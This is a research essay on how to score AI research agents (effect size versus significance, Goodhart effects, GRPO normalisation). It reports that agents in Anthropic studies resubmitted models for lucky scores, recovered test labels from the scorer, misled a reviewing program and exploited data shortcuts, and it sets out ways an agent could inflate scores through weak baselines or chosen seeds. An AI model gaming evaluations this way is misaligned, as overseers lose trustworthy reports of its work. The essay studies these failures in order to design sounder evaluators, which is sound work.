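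Counting losses also causes a problem, because most new ideas fail. After the first rewrite of a simple instruction, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites in Hu and Tang's test runs improved on the version they were meant to replace. An agent that loses reward for every such failure can do better by renaming a variable, which loses no reward on average. It would learn to avoid research unless it could already tell which ideas were promising.

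### Errors much larger than seed noise

So far the errors have followed a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. Seed noise behaves roughly this way, but a bug in the evaluation code, or validation text leaking into the training data, can produce a far larger apparent gain than a lucky seed could.

Suppose one experiment in 200 contains a bug that adds 0.01 nats to the estimate. The ideas' true effects again have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0007, each arm has 8 seeds, and the evaluator keeps every idea whose estimate is above some threshold.

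| Bar (nats) | Average true effect of kept ideas, no bugs | Average true effect of kept ideas, with bugs | Share of kept ideas that have the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 3% |
| 0.002 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 19% |
| 0.003 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 80% |
| 0.004 | 0.0021 | 0.00001 | 99% |

Raising the minimum effect size helps at first, but the benefit is gone by 0.004 nats. At that threshold, the evaluator is selecting experiments whose effects come from bugs, and the ideas they were testing are no better than ideas picked at random.

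Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They write a measured score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and look at the average true value among scores of at least t as t rises. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than on any exponential curve. If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and V has a sufficiently thinner tail, then

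$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V],$$

so extreme selection gains nothing at all. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as a bell curve's is, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected results instead rises without limit.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post where the result first appeared, explains the difference by how a very high score is most likely to arise. On a bell curve, each further step outwards is much less likely than the last, so a very high score usually combines a fairly large true effect with a fairly lucky error. With heavy tails, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous value than from two moderately large ones. That value is almost certainly an error if errors have the heavier tail, or a real discovery if true effects do.

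For an agent that edits training code, errors probably reach further. The best solution from the evolutionary search by Si and colleagues lowered the loss by 0.115 nats, whereas a model that has memorised leaked validation text could lower it by several times as much. (The bug in the table has a fixed size, so it is not heavy-tailed in the formal sense, but it does the same damage over that range.)

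Other work on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it, also finds that the tails matter. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), maximising a measure weakens its link to the goal only very slowly if its errors follow a bell curve, but can make it negatively correlated with the goal if they follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail.

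The theorem's weakest assumption is independence. Commenters on the original post objected that a strong optimiser looks for places where the measure fails, so the measure's errors would not resemble random noise. An agent that finds a leak in the validation data will use it again, and may stop looking for real improvements because the leak earns more reward.

Dependence can also do harm when the errors are thin-tailed. If an evaluator measured exceptionally good ideas perfectly but ordinary ones with a lot of noise, nearly all the very highest scores would belong to ordinary ideas that got lucky, even though the evaluator would be more accurate than one that measured every idea noisily. An agent could create this situation by running many seeds for its boldest changes and one seed for everything else. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption.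 In one of its examples with heavy-tailed errors, the true value falls towards zero faster when the error's tail is somewhat thinner, so the shape of the tail alone does not determine how dangerous a measure is.

### A cap or a pass mark

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case they describe. A significance reward is already bounded. Capping an effect-size reward bounds it too, and the capped reward still distinguishes small gains from medium ones.

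A cap also changes the incentive to add noise. Suppose the reward equals d but is capped at 0.0028 nats. A change with a true effect of exactly 0.0028 then receives an average reward of 0.0020 with one seed per arm and 0.0025 with 8, because noise can lower the reward but can't raise it above the cap. A cap therefore encourages an agent to measure its best ideas more precisely, while a floor encourages it to measure everything less precisely. An evaluator who imposes both may get either result, depending on which limit the estimates reach more often.

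It is hard to decide where to set the cap. A cap of 0.0028 nats would have given no credit for nearly all of the 0.115 nats that Si and colleagues' search gained. A cap of 0.12 would leave room for a discovery of that size, but a bug that produces an apparent gain of 0.5 nats would still earn as much as 86 real improvements of 0.0014. With a pass mark, the bug and the discovery would each earn only as much as one ordinary improvement.

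Neither limit stops bugs from being rewarded. In the table above, a pass mark of 0.003 nats would reward more bugs than real ideas. Very large results deserve suspicion, but a cap gives them the highest reward available. In the last part of his example, Neyman supposes that nobody knows how noisy each trial was. A measured quality of 2.8 is then the most convincing result, and anything higher makes the intervention look worse because a fault in the trial becomes the more likely explanation. An evaluator might do better to withhold the reward for any result above the cap until someone has inspected the code.

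Trimming can also happen earlier, in the data. Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues (2021) studied randomised trials in Amazon's supply chain, where a few extreme observations can dominate an average, and argued for aggressive truncation to control the variance. They also found that adopting changes when they were significant at the 5% level was far from the best policy there. Truncating individual runs keeps one extreme result from dominating an average, but it would not remove the effect of a leak that lowers the loss in all 8 runs.

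### Units, test sets and baselines

Unlike a significance reward, an effect-size reward depends on the units. A gain of two percentage points can count as 2 or as 0.02. If one agent works on several problems and the evaluator adds up the raw numbers, the agent will learn to spend its effort on the problems with bigger numbers.

The usual fix is to divide the effect by a standard deviation. In the running example, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.0014 nats, so an improvement of 0.0014 nats has a *standardised effect* of 1. But an agent can raise this ratio by reducing the standard deviation. If it moves both arms to a more stable set-up where the standard deviation is 0.0007 nats, the same improvement has a standardised effect of 2.

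An agent can inflate the standardised effect even more easily by choosing the test questions. Suppose a new prompt raises scores by 2 points on average, and the scores of individual questions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standardised effect is 2/20, or 0.1. If the agent narrows the test to questions of similar difficulty, where the standard deviation is 5, the same prompt with the same 2-point gain has an effect of 0.4. Dividing the gain by the standard error instead would let the agent raise its reward by running more seeds, as it can when it is rewarded for significance.

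An agent that can choose the test questions can also raise the raw effect by picking those on which its change works best. Kane and Staiger describe a similar opportunity in schools, where exemptions for pupils who were absent, had learning disabilities or spoke limited English gave staff considerable influence over who took the test. Massachusetts and Colorado responded by counting absent pupils as having failed. An agent's missing or crashed runs could likewise be given the worst possible score, so that leaving out a bad run never helps.

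An effect is measured as a difference from the baseline, so it also grows when the baseline is worse. If an agent leaves the baseline's learning rate badly tuned and this makes the baseline 0.01 nats worse, every idea that includes a better learning rate appears to gain an extra 0.01, about as much as seven real improvements of 0.0014. Running more seeds only measures the misleading difference more precisely. The agent could also train five batches of 8 baseline runs and keep the one that did worst by chance, which would add about 0.0006 nats to the estimate for every idea it then tests.

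Hu and Tang's experiments show how much the starting point can affect the size of an improvement, even without any manipulation. On the question-sorting task, a model that began with a one-sentence instruction improved its real accuracy by 37 to 39 points, nearly all of it in the first rewrite. When the same model began with a competent instruction, the change was between −2.2 and 4.3 points. An agent rewarded for improvement would therefore favour problems that nobody has worked on and avoid well-tuned systems, where a small gain may be worth more.

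A significance reward is just as easy to earn against a weak baseline, since a difference of 0.01 nats is 14 standard errors, but weakening the baseline further doesn't increase the reward. An effect reward grows with any further damage to the baseline. If the agent also controls the current version of the code and isn't penalised for making it worse, it can repeatedly damage the code, repair it, and collect a reward for the repair. Penalising the damage removes this incentive, because the penalty cancels the reward for the repair.

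## How have AI agents behaved when scored on effect size?

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked for days on a research problem, weak-to-strong supervision, and could get a graded score for every attempt. Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the problem and its usual measure.

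A small model first learns a task from correct labels. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The experimenters also train the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}},$$

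where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75.

The teacher's accuracy and the ceiling stay fixed during the search, so each extra point of student accuracy adds the same amount to the PGR. The PGR is therefore an effect reward, measured as a fraction of the gap, with no penalty for uncertainty. With 1,000 test questions, the student's accuracy in this example has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, or 0.07 in PGR, but the same accuracy would score 0.75 with any number of questions. A narrower gap makes the score noisier: if the ceiling were only 65%, an error of 1.4 points would move the PGR by 0.28.

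### Nine agents and a remote scorer

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using labels from a model an eighth of its size. They worked separately but shared findings and code. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a remote server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

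Two researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because 0.97 is the best of many scored attempts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

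Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) therefore tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding data, allowing retuned settings but no changes to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Lucky seeds on the chat data cannot explain gains on other data, so much of the best method's improvement was real.

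Some agents usefully reduced seed noise. One method with a PGR of 0.93 trained the model with 16 different seeds and averaged the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones. This cancels some of the noise, and anyone who reruns the whole procedure gets the same benefit.

In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. In the worked example, running unchanged code with 20 seeds and keeping the lowest loss would produce an apparent gain of about 0.0026 nats, nearly twice a real improvement of 0.0014. The model the agent keeps may really be a little better than the other 19, but the method is no better, so someone who reruns it with a new seed should expect an average result.

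Other agents found shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics task, where the model had to judge whether an answer was correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the model choose that answer. In the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of these groups contained more errors. They also ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents recovered correct test labels from the scorer's responses.

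Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully. An agent relying on lucky seeds can still gain from a few submissions, because the best of 10 worthless estimates is nearly half as inflated as the best of 1,000, and an agent exploiting a shortcut in the data needs only one.

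### What a significance test would have caught

A significance test guards only against chance results. Here is whether the agents' main ways of raising the score would still work if an evaluator reran them with new random seeds.

| How the score rose | Would it pass on fresh seeds? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the luckiest seed | Rarely | The rerun itself |
| Choosing the most common answer | Yes | Problems where that answer is often wrong |
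| Recognising which model wrote the code | Yes | Solutions by other models |
| Recovering test labels | Yes | Questions the scorer has never graded |
| Exploiting a quirk of one dataset or model | Yes | Other datasets and models |

The seeds have to be fresh. If the baseline's average is known precisely, the best of 20 runs with no real improvement typically has a p-value of about 0.03, so a test on the agent's chosen run would often pass. To avoid this, Jain and Linares's spacecraft system reruns the agent's best result with one new seed, and adds another only if the first is inconclusive.

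Running more seeds would not filter out the shortcuts. If a shortcut raises accuracy from 60% to 75% on 1,000 questions, the gain is about seven standard errors and would recur on every rerun. The improvement in accuracy is real, but it doesn't show how to learn from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues also held out test questions of a different kind from the training questions, such as harder coding problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too.

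The same limitation applies to methods that involve no cheating. Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and the score rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, so it wasn't the record-setter, although Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective. A reward for statistical significance in the small-model experiment would probably have given it full credit. It would have lost that reward if a second test on the production model had been required, but failing that test would not have shown that the method is useless there. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of asking the larger model for its preferences, and they suspect that they didn't get a strong enough signal from it.

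Selection can also happen when a system decides which experiments to write up. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that run and write up entire machine-learning studies. Both favoured experiments with strong results on the test data, even when the results on the training or validation data were weak. Luo and colleagues then had a language model check for this and three other faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. A p-value calculated from the published runs would likewise not account for the experiments left out of the paper.

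### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second study used a similar score with many more safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to stop ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

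Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed:

$$g_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%, so an agent can't score well by improving only on the easy benchmarks.

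However, the geometric mean magnifies noise in the weakest result. If luck raises the 1% to 3%, the overall score rises from 20% to 29%. With about 200 questions per benchmark on average and a baseline near 50%, sampling error alone is about 7% of the gap, so a rise from 1% to 3% is well within the noise. The score also cannot fall below zero, and an effect reward with a floor favours noisy tests.

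Anthropic reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap. The lowest figure was for sycophancy, after 221 attempts, and the highest was for reward hacking, after 44. Chen and colleagues note that selecting the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases the result upwards. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on benchmarks that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

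The improvement near the top of the rankings is less certain. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues tested four methods from across the ranking with Petri, a tool in which one AI model conducts adversarial conversations with another. On its scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, but the difference was well within the error. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Selecting methods based on noise in their scores would produce this pattern, but so would methods that suit the benchmarks better than real conversations.

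Using several benchmarks proved important. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. The gain on the first benchmark was far too large to be luck, so a reward for statistical significance would also have favored this method.

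### A lottery worth entering

A monitoring system, also built on Claude, read the record of each attempt, including the agents' reasoning. It found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping that noise would give it a higher score. Ten involved training data made to imitate a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the program that reviewed each method before training. Some fell into more than one category.

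In the speedrun, Claude called rerunning a candidate "a lottery" and decided against it. An agent in this study also called it a lottery, but concluded that this made replication "the rational move". The agent was right under this scoring, because the leaderboard ranked methods by individual scores and a poor rerun didn't lower the earlier score. If the evaluator had averaged all of a model's scores, rerunning it would have gained nothing on average.

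Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became a reported result. The count includes only attempts the monitor detected, and Anthropic warns that such plans may not appear in future models' reasoning.

Wen and colleagues gave no comparable rate for the first study, and the second used a newer model, different tasks and stricter safeguards. Neither study had a comparison group of agents rewarded for significance on the same task, so the results show what agents do to raise a graded score, but not how much of that behavior was due to the form of the score.

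### Significance as a gate

Chen and colleagues used a kind of significance test to detect harm. They rejected a method if its entire 95% confidence interval on any of three capability benchmarks lay below the untrained model's interval. Two intervals of equal width separate only when the difference between the scores reaches about 2.8 times its standard error, so this rule requires considerably stronger evidence of harm than an ordinary 5% test. With 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, a method could lower the model's score by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass.

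Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, five by between 9.5 and 12 points. No single drop was large enough to fail the test, but if the methods had been harmless and each score equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen only about once in a thousand times. The test had too little statistical power to protect the models' abilities, and Chen and colleagues accept that it only rules out a collapse. A retitled version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, claims only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

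A similar gate worked better when the measurement was more precise. In a separate run, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behavior. Petri's ratings served as the score, and a gate rejected any method that made the model significantly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100, while the highest-scoring rejected method reached 48.0, largely by refusing more. Without the gate, the search would have chosen the rejected method. Its safety gains would easily have passed a significance test, because it made the model safer on nine of the ten measures.

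The winning method barely passed the gate on refusals. A method failed if its entire interval for refusals lay above 1.024, and the winner's interval began at exactly 1.024. In another run with a larger model, the winner passed by 0.001. More refusals raised the safety score, so an agent had reason to increase them up to the limit. Agents can still aim for the cutoff when an evaluator combines an effect reward with a significance gate, even though passing the gate earns no reward by itself.

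### Rewarding a model for its ideas

In both of Anthropic's studies, the agents received their scores but their weights did not change, whereas Si and colleagues also trained the model that proposed the ideas. In addition to the task with the small language model described earlier, they had it propose improvements to an algorithm that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics questions. The reward for each of these ideas was the resulting model's accuracy on validation questions, or 0 if the code failed.

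More precisely, it was the highest accuracy the model reached at any check during training. This builds selection into each experiment. If ten checks had the same true accuracy and independent errors of one percentage point, the highest would be about 1.5 points too high on average. An idea that made accuracy fluctuate more would get a larger reward without being better.

Evolutionary search did well with this kind of reward. Si and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. On the language-model task, the best solution cut the time to reach a loss of 3.28 nats from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. These gains are much too large to be explained by selecting solutions that scored well by chance.

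On the mathematics task, as on the language-model task, reinforcement learning raised the average reward but not the best one. The average rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, while the best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear trend. Fewer crashes could explain the whole increase. If every idea that ran had only matched the 48% baseline, an increase in the share of working ideas from 53% to 71% would have produced the same rise in the average. The same calculation for the language-model task gives an increase from 63% to 80%.

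The model's reasoning also became shorter during training. Early on, ideas that came from longer reasoning crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated. The pressure to avoid crashes therefore favoured simple ideas.

The reward had the same form in both methods, so it can't be the only reason for their different results. Evolutionary search keeps the best ideas, while reinforcement learning makes ideas with above-average rewards more likely. Si and colleagues also used different models, running the search with Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 models but training a smaller one, Qwen3-30B. But the smaller model tried about 8,700 ideas on the language-model task, compared with 800 in each search.

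Agents can also settle on a few ideas without any training. When Wen and colleagues did not give their nine agents different starting points, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches and made less progress. In the study of ten failures, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But Chen and colleagues found no sign that teams with a wider range of ideas did better.

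Si and colleagues also found false improvements. During early development, models several times changed the attention mechanism (the part of a language model that draws on earlier text) to give it access to the words being predicted. Si and colleagues stopped this by holding the evaluation settings fixed and having the trained model predict one token at a time in the final test. They were less successful at keeping the ideas varied. They tried penalising similar ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and showing the model its earlier results, but saw no clear gains in the first rounds and ended those trials early.

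## Which rule gives a learning algorithm the more useful signal?

Si and colleagues trained their ideator only on a graded reward, so their results can't show whether a pass/fail reward would have worked better. The answer depends partly on how the learning algorithm uses rewards to update the model's weights.

### From rewards to updates

Language models usually learn from rewards through a *policy-gradient* method. The model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm scores the attempts, then adjusts the model's weights to make those with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's *advantage*. In the simplest version, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, so adding 10 to every reward in the group doesn't change the adjustments.

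Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, also divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of G rewards, the advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares this division with two alternatives. Dr. GRPO omits it, and DAPO drops any group whose rewards are all equal.

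The division makes the units irrelevant, so the effect reward no longer favours problems with bigger numbers.

Comparing attempts within a group also helps against weak baselines. If eight ideas share a baseline that is 0.01 nats too weak, all eight estimates rise by 0.01 and the advantages under the effect reward stay the same. Under the significance reward, all eight ideas would probably pass, and the algorithm would learn nothing from them. (If each attempt can choose its own baseline, weakening it still pays under either rule.)

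### Eight changes that all fail the test

Suppose an agent proposes eight changes to the training code and tests each with 8 seeds per arm, so an estimate has to exceed 0.00115 nats to pass.

| Change | True effect (nats) | Estimate (nats) | Advantage, significance reward | Advantage, effect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.0004 | −0.0007 | 0 | −0.79 |
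| D | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0.79 |
| E | −0.0001 | −0.0006 | 0 | −0.68 |
| F | −0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.45 |
| G | −0.0007 | −0.0013 | 0 | −1.47 |
| H | −0.0010 | −0.0005 | 0 | −0.57 |

None of the changes passes the significance test, so every significance reward is 0 and the weights stay the same. If each change has its own baseline, the group has used 128 training runs, which take more than two days on one machine at 25 minutes per run. DAPO would drop the group from the update, but only after those runs had finished.

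Under the effect reward, the algorithm makes A and B more likely and G much less likely. It also wrongly discourages C, which is a real improvement, and encourages F, which is harmful. But the estimates put 20 of the 28 pairs in the right order. If true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0007 nats, we should expect three pairs in four to be in the right order.

With true effects like these, about 35% of groups of eight contain no passing change. Lowering the cutoff from 5% to 0.5% raises that share to about 76%.

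Pass/fail rewards have the same weakness in other kinds of training. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained a model on physics problems it almost never solved and found that the reward improved its success on a problem only after it had produced a correct solution by itself. The weakness is a little milder with a significance reward, because noise sometimes pushes a small improvement past the cutoff. The agent can then eventually learn that such changes are better than worthless ones.

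In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), one reward gave half credit to repairs that ran but did not fully fix the fault. When a pass/fail reward replaced it, these repairs earned nothing, the same as complete failures, and the share of repairs that compiled fell from 88% to 84%.

### Eight changes that do nothing

Now suppose that all eight changes have a true effect of exactly zero, and one of them passes by luck.

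| Estimate (nats) | Advantage, significance reward | Advantage, effect reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0013 | 2.47 | 1.83 |
| 0.0005 | −0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.0003 | −0.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.0001 | −0.35 | 0.14 |
| −0.0002 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| −0.0004 | −0.35 | −0.56 |
| −0.0007 | −0.35 | −0.98 |
| −0.0009 | −0.35 | −1.27 |

Both rules produce a full-strength update here, even though there is nothing to learn. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the squares of the eight advantages always add up to 7 unless all the rewards are equal. The total is the same whether the rewards are pure noise or come from eight ideas with very different true effects.

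The significance reward updates the weights in response to noise less often than the effect reward does. In 66% of groups of eight worthless ideas, none reaches significance and the weights don't change. The effect reward changes them every time. Its updates favour each idea equally often, so they cancel out on average, but each one still moves the weights in a random direction.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of training models to make recommendations, describes an extreme case in which seven of eight rewards are equal and the eighth is higher. However small the difference, the eighth attempt gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if it had succeeded and they had failed. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error of GRPO's updates. The limit doubles when the variance of a group's rewards halves and everything else stays the same.

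The obvious remedy is to leave out the division. With the effect reward, a group of worthless ideas then produces an update about a quarter as strong as the update from a group whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.0028. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this remedy and found that it improved results when the rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

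Leaving out the division would not help the significance reward much either. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that doing so shrinks the advantages by nearly a factor of three when one of eight attempts succeeds. But they also shrink by about half when four of the eight succeed, so the groups' relative weights change little. A group with a single lucky pass still produces an update two thirds as strong as the strongest possible one.

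Another option, from *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the rewards on a common scale while giving little weight to groups whose rewards barely differ.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does help the effect reward in one way, by limiting the damage from a bug. No attempt in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.47, so a leak that appears to lower the loss by 0.5 nats gets about the same advantage as a lucky pass. However, the leak also makes the standard deviation so large that the other seven ideas get almost identical advantages, and the algorithm learns almost nothing about which of them is better.

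### How much information a cutoff discards

A pass or fail contains less information than the estimate behind it. To see how much less, suppose the true effect rises by a tiny amount h. The average estimate rises by h, against a standard error of s. The probability of passing, P = Φ(δ/s − c), rises by φ(c − δ/s)h/s, against a standard deviation of √(P(1−P)). Dividing each rise by its noise, squaring, and taking the ratio gives the share of the information that survives:

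$$\text{share} = \frac{\varphi(c-\delta/s)^2}{P(1-P)}.$$

The share is largest, at 2/π or about 64%, when the cutoff is at the median of the estimates, so that the idea passes half the time. At that share, 100 estimates are as informative as 157 pass/fail results.

| True effect (nats) | Probability of passing | Information kept | Pass/fail results worth one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 22% | 4.5 |
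| 0.0007 | 26% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 0.0014 | 64% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 0.0021 | 91% | 32% | 3.2 |
| 0.0028 | 99% | 7% | 15 |

Most untested ideas have effects near zero, where a strict cutoff discards most of the information about which ideas are better. If true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0007, the 5% test keeps 38% of the information in the estimates, and a 0.5% test keeps 17%. Passing every estimate above zero would keep 64%, but half of all ideas with no effect would also pass.

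Using a few levels instead of two recovers most of the loss. On a bell curve, two well-placed cutoffs keep 81% of the information and three keep 88%.

All these figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve, that the evaluator knows their standard deviation, and that the goal is to learn the average. Heavier tails can reverse the comparison. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and thicker tails, a cutoff at the median loses no information, and counting passes is twice as efficient as averaging the estimates, because a few extreme values can distort an average but not a count. The table should be roughly right for noise from random seeds, but it doesn't apply to errors caused by bugs.

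### Graded and pass/fail rewards in practice

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) includes a small pilot that compared four forms of the same reward. A small language model learned to write answers that a stronger model would mistake for its own. The reward came from the probability the stronger model assigned to having written the answer. After training, the pilot measured accuracy on about 300 mathematics questions and 300 programming tasks.

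| Form of the reward | Gain in mathematics (points) | Gain in programming (points) | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability | 21.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Log-odds | 15.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Probability | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| 1 if the probability exceeds one half, otherwise 0 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The pass/fail form had the smallest mean gain, but each mean has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so its gain can't be distinguished from those of the two middle forms. The pilot used only one training seed, so the standard errors don't include variation between seeds. The choice among graded forms mattered more than the choice between the plain probability and the pass/fail verdict. In programming, the pass/fail verdict did better than the plain probability.

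A reward that usually gives no signal can still be the better one if it measures the right thing. The main experiment used three seeds and included a different pass/fail reward, based on whether the answer was correct. This reward gave all four attempts the same score, and so no signal, in 74 to 93% of groups, whereas the graded reward did so in at most 1.1%. Yet the correctness reward led to higher accuracy in mathematics (71.9% against 68.8%) and programming (47.0% against 44.3%). The graded reward was slightly ahead on the other two tasks, by less than the spread between seeds.

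In *REVEALER*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether each element of a written prompt appears in a generated image. A pass/fail reward gave credit only for correct judgments, while a graded reward measured how close the model's score was to the human label. The model reached 79.6% accuracy with the graded reward and 77.5% with the pass/fail reward. Training was also steadier with the graded reward, but Shi and colleagues report no repeat runs for this comparison, so the accuracy gap of about two points could be due to the random seed.

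The clearest reduction in the number of trials comes from robot testing, which involved no training. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) compared four robot control policies by scoring the same recorded trials in two ways, as pass or fail and by how much of the task the robot completed. The graded scores were enough to rank all four policies after 1,419 trials, while the pass/fail scores still couldn't separate two of them after 560 more. The two analyses used different statistical tests, but the one for pass/fail scores was the most efficient available. Part of the reduction came from counting partial progress, which widened the gaps between policies, so the results don't measure the information lost to a cutoff alone.

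None of these graded rewards was an effect estimated from a noisy experiment. The loss of information and the behaviour of GRPO's division follow from arithmetic, so they apply to an agent's experiments wherever the assumptions hold. The size of the training gains may not carry over, because some of the extra detail in an effect estimate is noise from random seeds.

### Where coarser rewards did better

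The closest case to rewarding effect size favours coarse scores over the raw measurement. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. Earlier projects had used the measured speedup as the reward. Dai and colleagues instead gave −1 for incorrect output, 1 for a correct program, 2 if it was also more than 5% faster than the standard version, and 3 if it also beat an automatically optimised version by the same margin. They report that this trained the model significantly better than the raw speedup, which suffered from outliers and favoured programs that were easy to speed up.

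This is evidence against rewarding raw effect size, but only weak evidence for rewarding significance. The 5% margin was a fixed effect size rather than a test against noise, and the reward had four levels. Dai and colleagues also trained with PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Dividing rewards by the group's spread might have solved the problem of easy programs, since it gives every task the same weight.

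*CUDA-L1* (2025) kept the measured speedup as the reward but reduced its noise. It timed each program many times, took the median of several averages, and rounded the result towards no change, so that a ratio of 0.992 became 1.00. With this rounding, many groups of worthless changes would get equal rewards and so produce no update. But if one of eight results is a single rounding step above the rest, GRPO still gives it an advantage of 2.47, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

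Coarse rewards can also be harder to game. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models to make fewer factual errors. A pass/fail reward, given only when a checker found no contradiction with retrieved documents, reduced the share of false claims to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a graded reward based on the share of supported claims. Scores on a general test of helpfulness fell by 1.4% under the pass/fail reward and 22.8% under the graded one. The researchers' explanation is that a graded score gives partial credit for changes of style that happen to satisfy the checker.

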